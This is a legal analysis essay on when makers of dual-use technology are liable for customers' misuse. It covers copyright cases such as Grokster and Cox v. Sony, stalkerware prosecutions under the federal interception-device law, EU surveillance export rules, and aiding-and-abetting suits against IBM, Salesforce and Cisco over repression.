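The court said that a company's failure to filter is not enough to make it liable without other evidence of intent. Neither is profiting from heavy use, knowing that customers infringe, or offering them ordinary technical support and updates. But the court did hold it against both companies that they had answered users who asked how to play copyrighted films, because this was help with the infringement itself. By the same reasoning, a face-recognition company would encourage misuse if it explained to a police force how to search for demonstrators, but not if it only fixed the force's crashed server.

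The justices disagreed about whether, without evidence of inducement, the software would have had enough lawful use to pass the Betamax test. The studios' expert had classed 75% of the files as infringing and another 15% as probably infringing. Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices, compared the remaining 10% with the about 9% of Betamax recordings that programme owners had authorised. He argued that if 9% was substantial in 1984, so was 10% in this case, especially since lawful file-sharing was likely to grow. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also writing for three, replied that the evidence of lawful sharing was mostly anecdotal, and that even a large number of lawful copies could be a trivial part of the total.

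Breyer's comparison makes Grokster look better than it should, because the 9% leaves out the recording that the court had called fair use, which was most of what people did with a Betamax. The Betamax was used mainly for lawful purposes, unlike Grokster's software. But Breyer did have a point about the law. He read the 1984 decision as treating the authorised recordings as sufficient on their own, so a small share of lawful use could be enough.

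Ginsburg also objected that the lower courts had not clearly separated the uses of Grokster's own product from the uses of file-sharing technology in general. This distinction matters for software because a maker can pass almost any lawful-uses test if it may choose how broadly to describe its product. For example, the maker of an alert that flags people by ethnicity could call it "face recognition" and cite unlocking phones and finding missing children, although the alert does neither. The maker should have to defend the uses of the alert itself.

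### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music Entertainment and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to find people sharing songs illegally. MarkMonitor could trace the sharing to an internet address, which identifies a subscriber's connection, and it sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) describes how Cox says it handled infringement notices. It warned the subscriber after the second notice, and after further notices it cut off access, first until the subscriber responded and later until the subscriber telephoned. After 13 notices it could end the service, but it did so for only 32 subscribers, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands who hadn't paid their bills. Sony also produced statements in which Cox employees were unwilling to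 act because they wanted to protect revenue. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified.

Both figures could be right, since one concerns how many people stopped and the other what Cox did about those who carried on. A jury gave more weight to the second, finding Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarding $1 billion, or just under $100,000 a work. An appeals court threw out the award because it rejected one of the jury's two grounds for liability, finding that Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. But it upheld the other ground, that Cox had contributed to infringement by continuing to serve customers it knew would infringe.

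On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that as well. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, and seven joined the opinion by Clarence Thomas. The opinion holds that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service for that. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or "tailored" the service to it. Cox had done neither, since it had never promoted illegal copying and people use the internet for many other things.

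Under *Cox*, a service is "tailored" to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of tailoring a service, which is shaping it to suit a particular customer. Ochoa points out that the word does not appear in the 2005 opinion by Ginsburg that Thomas cites for the idea. The word may cause confusion, because the *Cox* opinion also says that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier", which sounds like the ordinary sense. A company that adds a feature purely to please pirates, but also has many law-abiding customers, would have tailored its service in the ordinary sense but not under the *Cox* definition.

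Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule far too generous. Under it, a provider could knowingly connect a company whose website contained only stolen films, or a man who said that another provider had cut him off after years of piracy. Sotomayor wrote that providers may now "sell an internet connection to every single infringer who wants one". She also argued that the rule leaves providers with no need for a 1998 law that protects them from liability if they have a reasonable policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. Thomas replied that the law only creates defences and never made anyone liable.

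Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted the infringement, relying on recent rulings about Twitter and the gun manufacturer Smith & Wesson that require an intention to help. Such an intention can sometimes be inferred from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing that the other person will shoot somebody could be liable without wanting anyone to be shot. But Cox's knowledge was too vague for that, because a notice identified only an internet connection, which might be used by a family, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, or a university hall of residence.

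This is a more convincing reason for Cox to win than the majority's, because it explains what would have to change for a provider to lose. It also fits the case of the bartender, who has a reason to refuse a drunk customer holding car keys, while the majority's rule makes no exception for such a case. But the majority's rule still lets the copyright owner sue the man in the shop, or the website, and it is simple enough that providers don't have to guess how much knowledge would make them liable.

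### Why the shield is broad

Lawful users are the first to benefit. A judge who stops the sale of a video recorder takes it away from parents who tape children's programmes as well as from pirates. In *Cox*, everyone who shared a connection with an infringer was at risk of losing internet access. Ochoa, who would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, still regards that loss as a disproportionate penalty for alleged copying.

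Breyer's opinion in *Grokster* gives the fullest argument about innovation. Inventors need to know before they sell a product whether it could ruin them. American copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, without proof of actual loss. For 10,000 works, that is between $7.5 million and $300 million. If liability depended on a judge's later estimate of how much lawful use was enough, a cautious inventor might abandon a useful product. Judges are also badly placed to make that estimate. In *Grokster*, the two sides' experts disagreed about whether a filter would work, and nobody suing over the early Betamax foresaw video rental shops.

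Even for Breyer, the rule protects a product only if its lawful uses are plausible and not merely imaginable. It covers photocopiers and search engines but not a device for unscrambling pay television, although someone might conceivably use such a device lawfully.

A third reason is that policing customers is difficult and can itself do harm. Cox could see that somebody in a coffee shop had downloaded a song, but not who. To find out, it would have had to watch its subscribers more closely. The same is true of much software. A company that wanted to be sure no police force was misusing its face-matching service would have to inspect the searches, and so would acquire records about the people it hoped to protect.

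### How far copyright reasoning carries

All three cases are about copyright, so they do not decide who is liable when software helps someone discriminate or spy. Even within copyright, *Cox* did not address vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits directly from an infringement and has the power to stop it. Ochoa explains that trademark law still makes a supplier liable if it continues to serve someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. That is nearly the rule that *Cox* rejected for copyright, and Ochoa expects trademark defendants to challenge it.

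The Congressional Research Service expects the Supreme Court's ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies, social networks and online marketplaces over copyright infringement by their users (*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). It adds that Congress could change the rule by amending the Copyright Act.

Part of the reasoning could apply to other laws. Thomas started from the principle that when Congress wants to make one person liable for another's wrong, it normally says so. That principle comes from a 1994 case about securities fraud, and a maker sued under another federal law that doesn't mention accomplices can rely on it too. The concern for lawful users and new products applies to face recognition as much as to video recorders.

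The argument about monopoly doesn't carry over to surveillance software. Film studios that could block the Betamax would have controlled a market in machines, and the Supreme Court was right to worry about that in 1984. A person whom the police stop because of an ethnic alert isn't trying to control a market. Victims of surveillance also find it harder to sue the person who directly wronged them. Record companies can find infringers and have sued thousands of them, but people who are secretly monitored usually don't know it, so telling them to sue the software's user is often no help.

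The lawful-uses test also depends on what local law allows. Ethnic alerts are legal inside China, so a maker that sells one there could pass the test. Passing therefore shows that a product is useful to people who obey the law, which is some evidence that it does good, but it can't show that using the product as intended wrongs no one.

*Sony* and *Cox* also concern companies that offered the same thing to everybody. The opening of the *Cox* opinion refers to a service provided "to the general public". Engineers who adapt an alert for one police force are supplying a customised product, and a court could reasonably examine that product by itself.

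### Products designed for secret listening

In 1968 Congress passed a law on bugging equipment, section 2512 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Manufacture, distribution, possession, and advertising of wire, oral, or electronic communication intercepting devices*. The law makes it a crime to intentionally make, sell or possess a device if the person knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The device must also have some connection with the mail or with trade across state borders. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

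This law is much stricter than the copyright rule. A prosecutor doesn't need to show that any customer intercepted anything, whereas inducement requires an actual infringement. A maker can't escape liability just by pointing to some lawful use, because the word "primarily" means the law can cover products that also have lawful uses. "Reason to know" also covers a maker who deliberately avoided thinking about the product's main use.

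A separate part of section 2512 covers advertising and applies to any device. An ordinary voice recorder is not primarily useful for eavesdropping, but someone who advertises it as a way to eavesdrop secretly commits an offence. Congress therefore made design and marketing independent grounds for guilt, and the maker chooses both before any customer acts.

Section 2512 exempts telephone and internet companies in the normal course of their business, as well as governments and their contractors. Police can lawfully listen in secret if they have a warrant, so somebody must be free to supply them. As a result, the section hardly restricts surveillance systems that companies build for American police forces. It also covers only the interception of communications, so it does not apply to street cameras that recognise faces or to location trackers.

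Prosecutors have applied the law to "stalkerware", software for secretly monitoring someone else's phone or computer. The first case against the seller of a phone app came in 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App*, StealthGenie recorded calls, copied messages and photographs, and could switch on the phone's microphone to pick up any conversation within 15 feet. A buyer needed only a few minutes with the phone to install it, and most victims could not detect it.

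The indictment of Hammad Akbar, who ran the company, relied on what the company had written as well as on what the app did. The company's business plan named the market as people who suspected a spouse or partner of cheating. The website carried testimonials on the same theme, which Akbar and others had allegedly made up. A prosecutor said the app had "little use beyond invading a victim's privacy". Akbar pleaded guilty. VOA reported that the court fined him $500,000 and made him hand over the source code.

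The next conviction came more than eleven years later. Bryan Fleming sold pcTattletale, which recorded everything on a victim's screen and let the buyer watch the recordings remotely. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* quotes Fleming's plea agreement, which says he advertised directly to "persons wanting to spy on spouses or partners without their knowledge". An undercover agent had posed as a customer and as someone who wanted to help market the product. Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026. In April a judge fined him $5,000, and The Record's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* reports that he served one day in custody.

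These cases show that "we only sold the software" is no defence under section 2512. They leave the boundary of the law unclear because both men pleaded guilty and had advertised to suspicious partners, so no judge had to decide whether the design alone would have been enough to convict them. Prosecutions are also rare. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, lists two under this section for the 2026 fiscal year. Makers may worry less about a strict law that prosecutors rarely use, and that led to a $5,000 fine when they did, than about a more lenient one that private companies enforce with billion-dollar lawsuits.

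### When the maker stores the messages

Victims can sometimes sue for themselves. Javier Luis, in Florida, had an apparently platonic online friendship with Catherine Zang, in Ohio. Her husband, Joseph, was suspicious and secretly installed a program called WebWatcher on her computer (Gilman, *Luis v. Zang*, 2016). He used the messages it captured to get better terms in their divorce, according to Justia's *Luis v. Zang* (2016). Luis settled with everyone he had sued except Awareness Technologies, which made WebWatcher.

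The trial judge dismissed the claim because Joseph, not Awareness, had installed the program. The judge's view, as reported in Fenwick's *The Sixth Circuit Expands Potential Federal Wiretap Act Liability*, was the neutral tool defence: a company is not liable merely for making a product that others use to break the law.

A federal appeals court revived the case by two votes to one because the defence didn't answer Luis's allegation that WebWatcher sent captured messages to Awareness's own servers, almost as soon as people typed them, for customers to read there. If so, the company was intercepting some of the messages itself. According to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Cloud Storage Trips Up Spyware Software Service Under the Wiretap Act*, Awareness was potentially liable for saving the messages, not for selling the software.

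The Sixth Circuit assumed that Luis's allegations were true and decided only that his case could continue. It accepted that someone in his position might sue over a breach of section 2512 if the maker had also taken an active part in the interception. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy's *Sixth Circuit Allows Lawsuit to Proceed Against Electronic Monitoring Software Company* overstates the ruling by saying the court found the company liable as a manufacturer under that section.

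In Luis's case, unlike that of the Betamax, the maker stayed involved after the sale. Awareness's servers existed to receive the messages of people under surveillance, whereas Cox carried whatever its subscribers sent and had no particular interest in illegal songs. A maker that runs a spying service may therefore be unable to defend itself by pointing to its users' free choice.

### Hacking tools and surveillance exports

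Germany had to decide what a primary-design test means for tools that both criminals and security specialists need. Section 202c of its criminal code, enacted in 2007, punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. The law alarmed security specialists because they test a company's network by attacking it with the company's permission, often using the same programs as criminals.

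The head of a security firm and a computer science professor were among those who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court declined to take up their complaints because it concluded that the law didn't put them at risk. A program is illegal only if someone developed or altered it with the intention that people use it for crime. There must also be outward evidence of that intention, such as the form of the program, or sales and advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. It is not enough that the program is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable. The court added that a tester who obtains real malicious software to check a client's defences, with the client's consent, is not preparing a crime.

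This is a good way to apply a design test to dual-use software. It protects security testers without excusing every maker, and it relies on much the same evidence as *Grokster*. A password-cracking program sold to network managers would pass, but it would fail if it included a feature for emptying strangers' bank accounts. The test's weakness is that a careful criminal can write a manual that doesn't mention the criminal use. If nothing else shows the maker's purpose, the only evidence left is the program's design.

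The European Union uses a similar idea to control exports. Regulation 2021/821 defines "cyber-surveillance items" as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. If the authorities warn an exporter that a buyer may use an item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, the exporter may need a licence even if the item is not on the EU's control list. If the exporter's own checks show that a buyer intends such a use, the exporter must tell the authorities, who then decide whether the export needs a licence.

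Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, covert surveillance must be the main purpose of a product's design but need not be its only possible use. Face recognition has many other purposes and does not count automatically, though a particular product might. On that reading, the engine that unlocks a phone is outside the definition, but a system that picks members of a minority out of a crowd without their knowledge could well be inside it. The rule depends on both the product's design and what the exporter knows about the customer. It usually leads to a licence application, a much milder consequence than prison.

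### One app under both tests

A hypothetical app copies a phone's messages to whoever installed it. Of its 100,000 buyers, 90% are parents who want to know who their children are talking to. The app hides its icon, so the person carrying the phone can't tell it is there. Its advertisements promise to help buyers "catch a cheating spouse".

If a court borrowed the lawful-uses test from copyright, the app would pass easily. Some American courts allow parents to consent on behalf of a young child, so many of the 90,000 parents are probably acting lawfully, which is far more lawful use than Grokster could show. The company would still be liable for inducement when customers spy on their spouses, because it invited them to do so. If it had advertised only to parents, it would escape liability altogether, even if it knew that some of the other 10,000 buyers were spying on their partners and, under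 *Cox*, even if it knew which ones.

The result is different under section 2512 because the test is secrecy, and a parent's monitoring may be lawful and still be secret. If 60,000 of the parents never tell the child about the app, and the other 10,000 buyers are all spying on partners, then 70% of customers are intercepting messages secretly. The parents' use was the company's best defence under the lawful-uses test, but here their secret monitoring counts against it. The exception for governments supports this reading. Police who listen with a warrant are acting lawfully, so Congress would not have needed to exempt their suppliers if lawful secret listening never counted.

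The company could reply that the legal test is what the design is primarily useful for, which counting customers can't settle. A parent mainly wants to protect a child, and secrecy may be incidental. But a hidden icon is useful only for secrecy, so a prosecutor would have a strong argument, though not a certain one. The case against the advertisements is easier to make, because they promote secret interception, and such promotion is an offence whatever the app's design and whoever buys it.

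Changing one feature at a time shows which fact matters to which test.

| Version of the app | Lawful-uses test, with inducement | Section 2512 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden icon, advertisements about spouses | Liable if customers spy as the advertisements suggest | Advertising offence, and probably a design offence |
| Hidden icon, advertisements about child safety | Not liable | Uncertain: depends on whether secrecy is the main use of the design |
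| Visible icon, advertisements about secretly watching a spouse | Liable if customers manage to do it | Advertising offence only |
| Visible icon, advertisements about child safety | Not liable | No offence |

The tests give the same result for the advertisements but different results for the hidden icon, because each was written with a different remedy in mind. The studios wanted the Betamax taken off the market or crippled, and either would have deprived millions of people of a useful machine. In that situation, it makes sense to ask whether the product has any substantial lawful use. The maker of the monitoring app, by contrast, can show the icon and keep every other function, so most of its lawful customers would lose very little.

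A father who suspects that an adult stranger is grooming his daughter may have good reason to read their messages without either of them knowing. The primary-design test sacrifices the interests of parents like him to protect the much larger number of people whose partners could otherwise buy the same app to spy on them. That choice is defensible, but a law that considers only the product's design can obscure the trade-off between the two groups.

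## Liability for knowingly helping: surveillance built for governments

People tortured after a government used software to trace them can seldom sue that government. States usually have immunity in foreign courts, and judges at home may answer to the officials responsible. Some victims have therefore sued the company that supplied the software, usually for aiding and abetting, which means consciously and culpably helping another person's wrong to succeed. Inducement, the claim that succeeded against Grokster, doesn't fit these cases well, because police who already persecute a minority don't need a supplier to encourage them.

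### What a victim has to show

American courts still take the elements from a 1983 burglary case, *Halberstam v. Welch*. Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch, who stole from houses, and she did the paperwork for selling what he brought home. During one break-in Welch killed the householder. Hamilton was not there and had not planned the killing, but a federal appeals court held her liable for it. The victim's family had to establish three things:

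1. Somebody else committed a wrong that caused the harm.
2. The helper was aware of playing a part in something illegal.
3. The helper knowingly gave substantial assistance.

Suppose a police force uses an ethnic alert to decide whom to detain. The first element may be hard to show, because the detentions may be legal where they happen. Victims therefore often rely on international law, which forbids torture and prolonged arbitrary detention whatever local law allows. The second element is easy to show against the people who wrote the alert but hard to show against the company that made the cameras' cables. The third depends on how much the alert helped the police find the people they detained.

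Courts disagree about what state of mind makes a helper liable. Some require only that the helper knew the assistance would contribute to the wrong, while others require that the helper acted for the purpose of bringing it about. Under the first test, a company that builds an ethnic alert purely for money is liable if it knew the alert would contribute to the wrong. Under the second, it can argue that its purpose was to get paid and that it didn't care whether the police ever used the alert.

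### The gas suppliers

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that supplied Zyklon B, a cyanide-based pesticide used against lice and other vermin. The SS used it to murder people in concentration camps. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. According to the court's legal adviser, the prosecution had to prove that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what the SS was using it for, but not that they wanted anyone to die.

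Tesch denied knowing that the gas was used to kill people. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were both hanged, and acquitted Drosihn, a subordinate with no influence over the sales. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), a Ninth Circuit ruling on surveillance technology in China, Judge Marsha Berzon remarked that selling a delousing agent would be legal in another context. She contrasted the Tesch verdict with a later trial at Nuremberg, in which an American tribunal acquitted directors of the chemical company IG Farben over sales of poison gas because the evidence did not show that they knew its criminal purpose.

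The two trials show that a lawful use doesn't protect a supplier who knows that a particular customer is using the product for murder. Under the copyright rule in *Cox*, a pesticide with so many lawful uses would have passed. The Hamburg case isn't a pure test of the knowledge standard, though, because a former employee of the firm testified to having read a travel report in which Tesch himself proposed using gas on people. If the court believed that testimony, it could have convicted Tesch under the stricter standard too.

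### Is knowledge enough?

The best argument for requiring purpose comes from the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which punishes a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An American judge who applies international law has to find a rule that the world's countries accept. Judge Robert Katzmann, in New York, reasoned that purpose is the only such standard, because some sources of international law don't condemn people who merely know they are helping a crime. Federal appeals courts in New York and Virginia adopted the purpose standard.

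The Ninth Circuit rejected the purpose test in 2023. That test relies on the wording of the Rome Statute, which provides that its definitions don't limit other international law. Negotiators chose the word "purpose" as a compromise between countries that wanted a stricter test and those that wanted a looser one, and they left it undefined. It might mean a helper's only purpose, the main purpose, or a purpose that a court infers from what the helper knew would follow. Elsewhere the treaty counts people as intending a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events, so intent there is hardly different from knowledge. The courts that tried war criminals after 1945, and the later tribunals for Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone, mostly required only knowledge.

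The Ninth Circuit is more persuasive on the history. Katzmann's argument for caution is harder to dismiss, because a judge who picks the looser rule makes people liable under a standard that some countries refused to write into a treaty. But the stricter rule has an awkward result. Almost any commercial supplier can say it was interested only in the money, so the rule excuses indifference, the state of mind people usually suspect in a company.

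Suppliers briefly had another defence. In 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, who had sent supplies to Bosnian Serb forces. Those forces were fighting a war as well as committing crimes, and the judges held that the help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. This rule strongly favoured makers of general-purpose software, but the tribunal unequivocally rejected it in January 2014, less than a year later. Under the present rule, the help, of whatever kind, must have a substantial effect on the crime.

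### IBM in South Africa

A lawsuit over apartheid shows how much can depend on whether liability requires knowledge or purpose. Black South Africans alleged that IBM had supplied computers, software, training and support that the government used to strip them of their citizenship. Officials needed records and identity documents to assign Black people to nominally independent "homelands". The plaintiffs said some of the software was designed specifically to produce those documents.

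In 2009 a federal judge in New York allowed the claim to proceed, ruling that a helper could be liable for knowingly assisting an abuse, even without intending it. As the Ninth Circuit recounts, the judge noted that the government had allegedly used IBM's equipment to produce the records it needed to denationalise a large part of the Black population. Later that year, in another case, the appeals court above that judge ruled that the helper's purpose must be to assist the abuse. The plaintiffs in IBM's case lost in that court in 2015. The judges were willing to assume that designing such technology in the United States connected the case closely enough to the country for American courts to hear it, but they saw nothing to suggest that IBM's purpose was to denationalise anyone. In 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, which ended the lawsuit without a trial.

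IBM therefore never had to prove that its computers were neutral tools, and no court found that they were. The plaintiffs' most specific allegation was about software for identity documents, which resembles an ethnic alert more than a general-purpose computer. A court that requires proof of purpose may still dismiss such a claim if the plaintiffs can show only that the company knew what its customer was doing.

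### Products that anyone can have

In January 2017 a gunman from the Islamic State group killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law that expressly makes helpers liable. The group had used the platforms to recruit and raise money. The family said the companies had known this for years and done too little about it, and that their software had recommended the group's posts to people likely to be interested.

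The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Clarence Thomas wrote that the companies had treated the group like their billions of other users, at arm's length and with little interest in what it posted. Their recommendation software matched all content with users in the same way. Thomas pointed out that criminals also use mobile phones and email, and that nobody thinks a phone company guilty for selling its service to the public. Failing to stop a wrong does not usually count as helping with it unless the company had a separate duty to act.

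General suppliers can still be liable under the decision. Courts consider a supplier's knowledge and its help together, so the more it helped a particular attack, the less evidence of intent is needed. Thomas also accepted that a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold a terrorist group something especially dangerous.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) dealt with design in more detail. Mexico sued American gun manufacturers, alleging that they knew some dealers were selling to traffickers who armed the drug cartels. A federal law protects gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but not if the company knowingly broke a law on selling guns. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had done so by aiding and abetting the dealers. The Supreme Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico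 hadn't identified any particular illegal sale that the manufacturers had helped with. They sold mainly to distributors, and Mexico didn't specify in its complaint which dealers they allegedly knew to be corrupt.

Mexico also argued that the manufacturers had designed and marketed guns to appeal to the cartels. It pointed to military-style rifles, pistols with Spanish names or pictures from Mexican history, and serial numbers that criminals could easily remove. Kagan replied that many law-abiding people buy such rifles and that the pistols may appeal to millions of Hispanic Americans. She added that the companies' failure to make the serial numbers harder to remove didn't show that they had joined in the crimes.

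The ruling's approach to evidence about design is sensible, and it offers little help to the maker of a Uyghur alert, which does not have many innocent buyers. But the ruling also means that a maker can know a feature is very useful to criminals without being an accomplice.

Kagan compared the case with *Direct Sales* (1943), in which a mail-order drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than any honest practice could need. The company offered bulk discounts and kept encouraging him to buy. Morphine was a lawful medicine, and the company sold it to many other doctors, but the Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with him. A software maker might be in a similar position if it kept expanding a police force's face-matching system after learning that the force used it mainly on demonstrators.

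### Help fitted to one client

Salesforce sells software that businesses use to keep track of customers. One of its clients was Backpage, a website notorious for advertising prostitution, including the prostitution of children. A girl known in court as G.G. ran away from home at 13, and a trafficker advertised her on the site. She and her mother sued Salesforce.

In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), a federal appeals court in Chicago voted two to one to let the case go forward. The plaintiffs alleged that Salesforce had repeatedly consulted Backpage about its needs, adapted the software to them and helped the business to grow while the authorities were publicly accusing Backpage of enabling trafficking. David Hamilton's majority opinion contrasted this active relationship with the distant one in *Taamneh*. The case would have been weaker if Salesforce had only sold Backpage an off-the-shelf program.

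*Salesforce* is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat aiding and abetting. The family sued under a trafficking law that covers anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture they knew, or should have known, was engaged in trafficking. "Should have known" is easier to prove than knowledge. The court also had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not find that Salesforce had done anything wrong. Still, the ruling gives software makers a reason to be careful about custom work, because a company that does it can no longer say it treated the client like everyone else.

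### What the plaintiffs said Cisco did

The lawsuit against Cisco Systems, a Californian company that makes networking equipment, involved both custom work and severe repression. Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that began in China in the early 1990s and had an estimated 70 to 100 million followers by 1999. That year the Communist Party set out to suppress it, using methods that included labour camps, torture and forced renunciations of belief. In 2011 a group of practitioners and relatives sued Cisco in California. The plaintiffs eventually numbered thirteen Chinese nationals and one American.

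They alleged that Cisco had helped to design and build the Golden Shield, a national network for monitoring the internet and sharing police records. According to the complaint, China's own engineers could not yet build such a system. It described a good deal of work that no ordinary buyer of networking equipment would want:

- Cisco created a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity typical of Falun Gong practitioners, and updated it regularly.
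- It connected databases of practitioners' families, contacts and past interrogations, so that police across the country could consult them.
- It later added a tool that it marketed as able to recognise Falun Gong emails, which often contained pictures.
- It trained police officers, and agents of the Party office in charge of the persecution, to use these functions.

The plaintiffs also said that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, had met China's president several times from 1998 onwards to discuss the project. Brochures at trade shows in Beijing allegedly offered Cisco's services for *douzheng* (a Party term for a campaign of persecution) against Falun Gong, and a Cisco engineer allegedly called *douzheng* a "major purpose" of the software. Shareholders had raised human rights concerns in seven resolutions between 2002 and 2010, and the US State Department had reported on the abuses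 every year since 1999.

Each plaintiff claimed that the authorities had used the Golden Shield to identify them or a relative. Some said interrogators had used its records during torture. *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) quotes their account of a man whose interrogators poured ice water on him and confronted him with his emails and his anonymous authorship of a Falun Gong website.

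All of these were allegations, but some evidence about the marketing has come from outside the lawsuit. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, reports that documents leaked in 2008 showed Cisco treating the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity and quoting a Chinese official who called Falun Gong an "evil cult". The Associated Press also reviewed a Cisco presentation from that year, in which the company claimed that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material online. Quoting the official doesn't show that Cisco agreed with him, and the 90% figure may have been a sales exaggeration. Software that recognises banned material also doesn't necessarily identify the person who posted it. But the presentation makes it hard to believe that nobody at Cisco had connected the products with Falun Gong.

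### Cisco's answer

Cisco denied the accusations. When the lawsuit began, it said it did not customise its products to facilitate censorship or repression. Its lawyer, Kathleen Sullivan, later told the appeals court, "We make switchers and routers. We don't sell instruments of torture" (Daily Journal, *7 dissents as 9th Circuit revives case*). The company also argued that the police could have used its tools lawfully. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, American export rules restricted sales of crime-control equipment to China but did not ban sales of networking equipment, and Cisco said it was entitled to rely on that distinction.

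If Cisco has described its products accurately, its position was close to that of the maker of a general face-matching engine, and it had no control over much of what the Chinese police did. If the plaintiffs are right, it built the equivalent of the ethnic alert. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can sell ordinary routers and write special software for the same customer. Only evidence about what Cisco's engineers made could settle the question.

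### The ruling of 2023

A trial judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2014, before anyone had tested the evidence. The plaintiffs had sued under two laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners for a "tort", or civil wrong, that violates international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows a torture victim to sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. The judge thought the complaint showed too little connection with the United States and too little about what Cisco knew or what effect its help had.

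In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived most of the case. Taking the allegations as true, it found that Cisco's technology had substantially helped Chinese police to identify, detain and torture people, partly because China had no equivalent of its own at the time. The court also rejected the argument that the technology's lawful uses protected Cisco from liability. The Golden Shield served some legitimate police work, but that did not reduce Cisco's alleged contribution to the persecution. The tribunal that convicted Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, had likewise judged the satellite phones and guesthouse he supplied to rebels in Sierra Leone by their effect, not by whether phones are dangerous in themselves.

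The court noted that a decision not to restrict exports of a product in general doesn't permit every sale of it. This seems right. A shopkeeper needs no licence to sell kitchen knives but still may not sell one to a customer who has just said he plans to kill someone. The judges allowed the claim against the company under the 1789 law but not the one against its two executives, because the executives' own acts had too weak a link with the United States. They let the American plaintiff sue the executives under the 1991 law. Judge Morgan Christen agreed about the 1991 law but would have dismissed the other claims, because a verdict on them would require an American court to find that the Chinese government had broken international law.

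### What the Supreme Court decided, and didn't

On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended both sets of claims in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that judges have no authority to create new rights to sue over breaches of international law. The 1789 law gives courts the power to hear certain cases, but in Barrett's view only Congress can create new rights to sue, and cases about foreign atrocities nearly always affect foreign policy. The Court had left room in 2004 for judges to recognise a few new claims. It now removed that possibility but left in place three old claims, for piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

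Under this part of the decision, the plaintiffs could not have sued even the torturers, so they could not sue Cisco for helping with the torture. The result would have been the same if Cisco had admitted all the allegations, so this reasoning does not support the neutral tool defence.

The second part, on the 1991 law, does distinguish helpers from the people they help. Barrett read "subjects" as requiring a causal connection between torturer and victim, while a helper may be one or more steps removed. The law doesn't mention aiding and abetting, and Barrett relied on the same 1994 securities case that Thomas used in *Cox*. Her reading of "subjects" resembles the idea of an intervening act, but it interprets only one word in one law, and she did not claim that people who help torturers are innocent.

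Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that an informant who tells a torturer about a victim's weaknesses, or a company that equips the torture chamber, has subjected the victim to torture. On the 1789 law, she pointed out that Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and that China had not joined the case or objected to it. That is a good reply to the claim that this particular lawsuit would have damaged foreign relations, but it doesn't answer Barrett's argument about who may create a right to sue. Sotomayor responded to that argument separately, with evidence of what Congress expected in 1789. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) reports that three justices dissented on the 1789 law, but only Sotomayor did on the 1991 law.

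| Question | Trial court, 2014 | Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Supreme Court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can these plaintiffs sue Cisco under the 1789 law? | No | Yes | No |
| Can a victim sue someone for aiding torture under the 1991 law? | No | Yes | No |
| Did the complaint describe substantial help? | No | Yes | Not decided |
| Did it describe enough knowledge? | No | Yes | Not decided |
| Did Cisco in fact help the persecution? | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided |

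Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who supported the plaintiffs in a brief, writes that the ruling "effectively cleared the way" for American companies to assist repressive governments. This worry about incentives is fair. The law firm White & Case sees the ruling as welcome clarity for companies and expects fewer large settlements. But a company would be mistaken to read the decision as approval of what the plaintiffs described.

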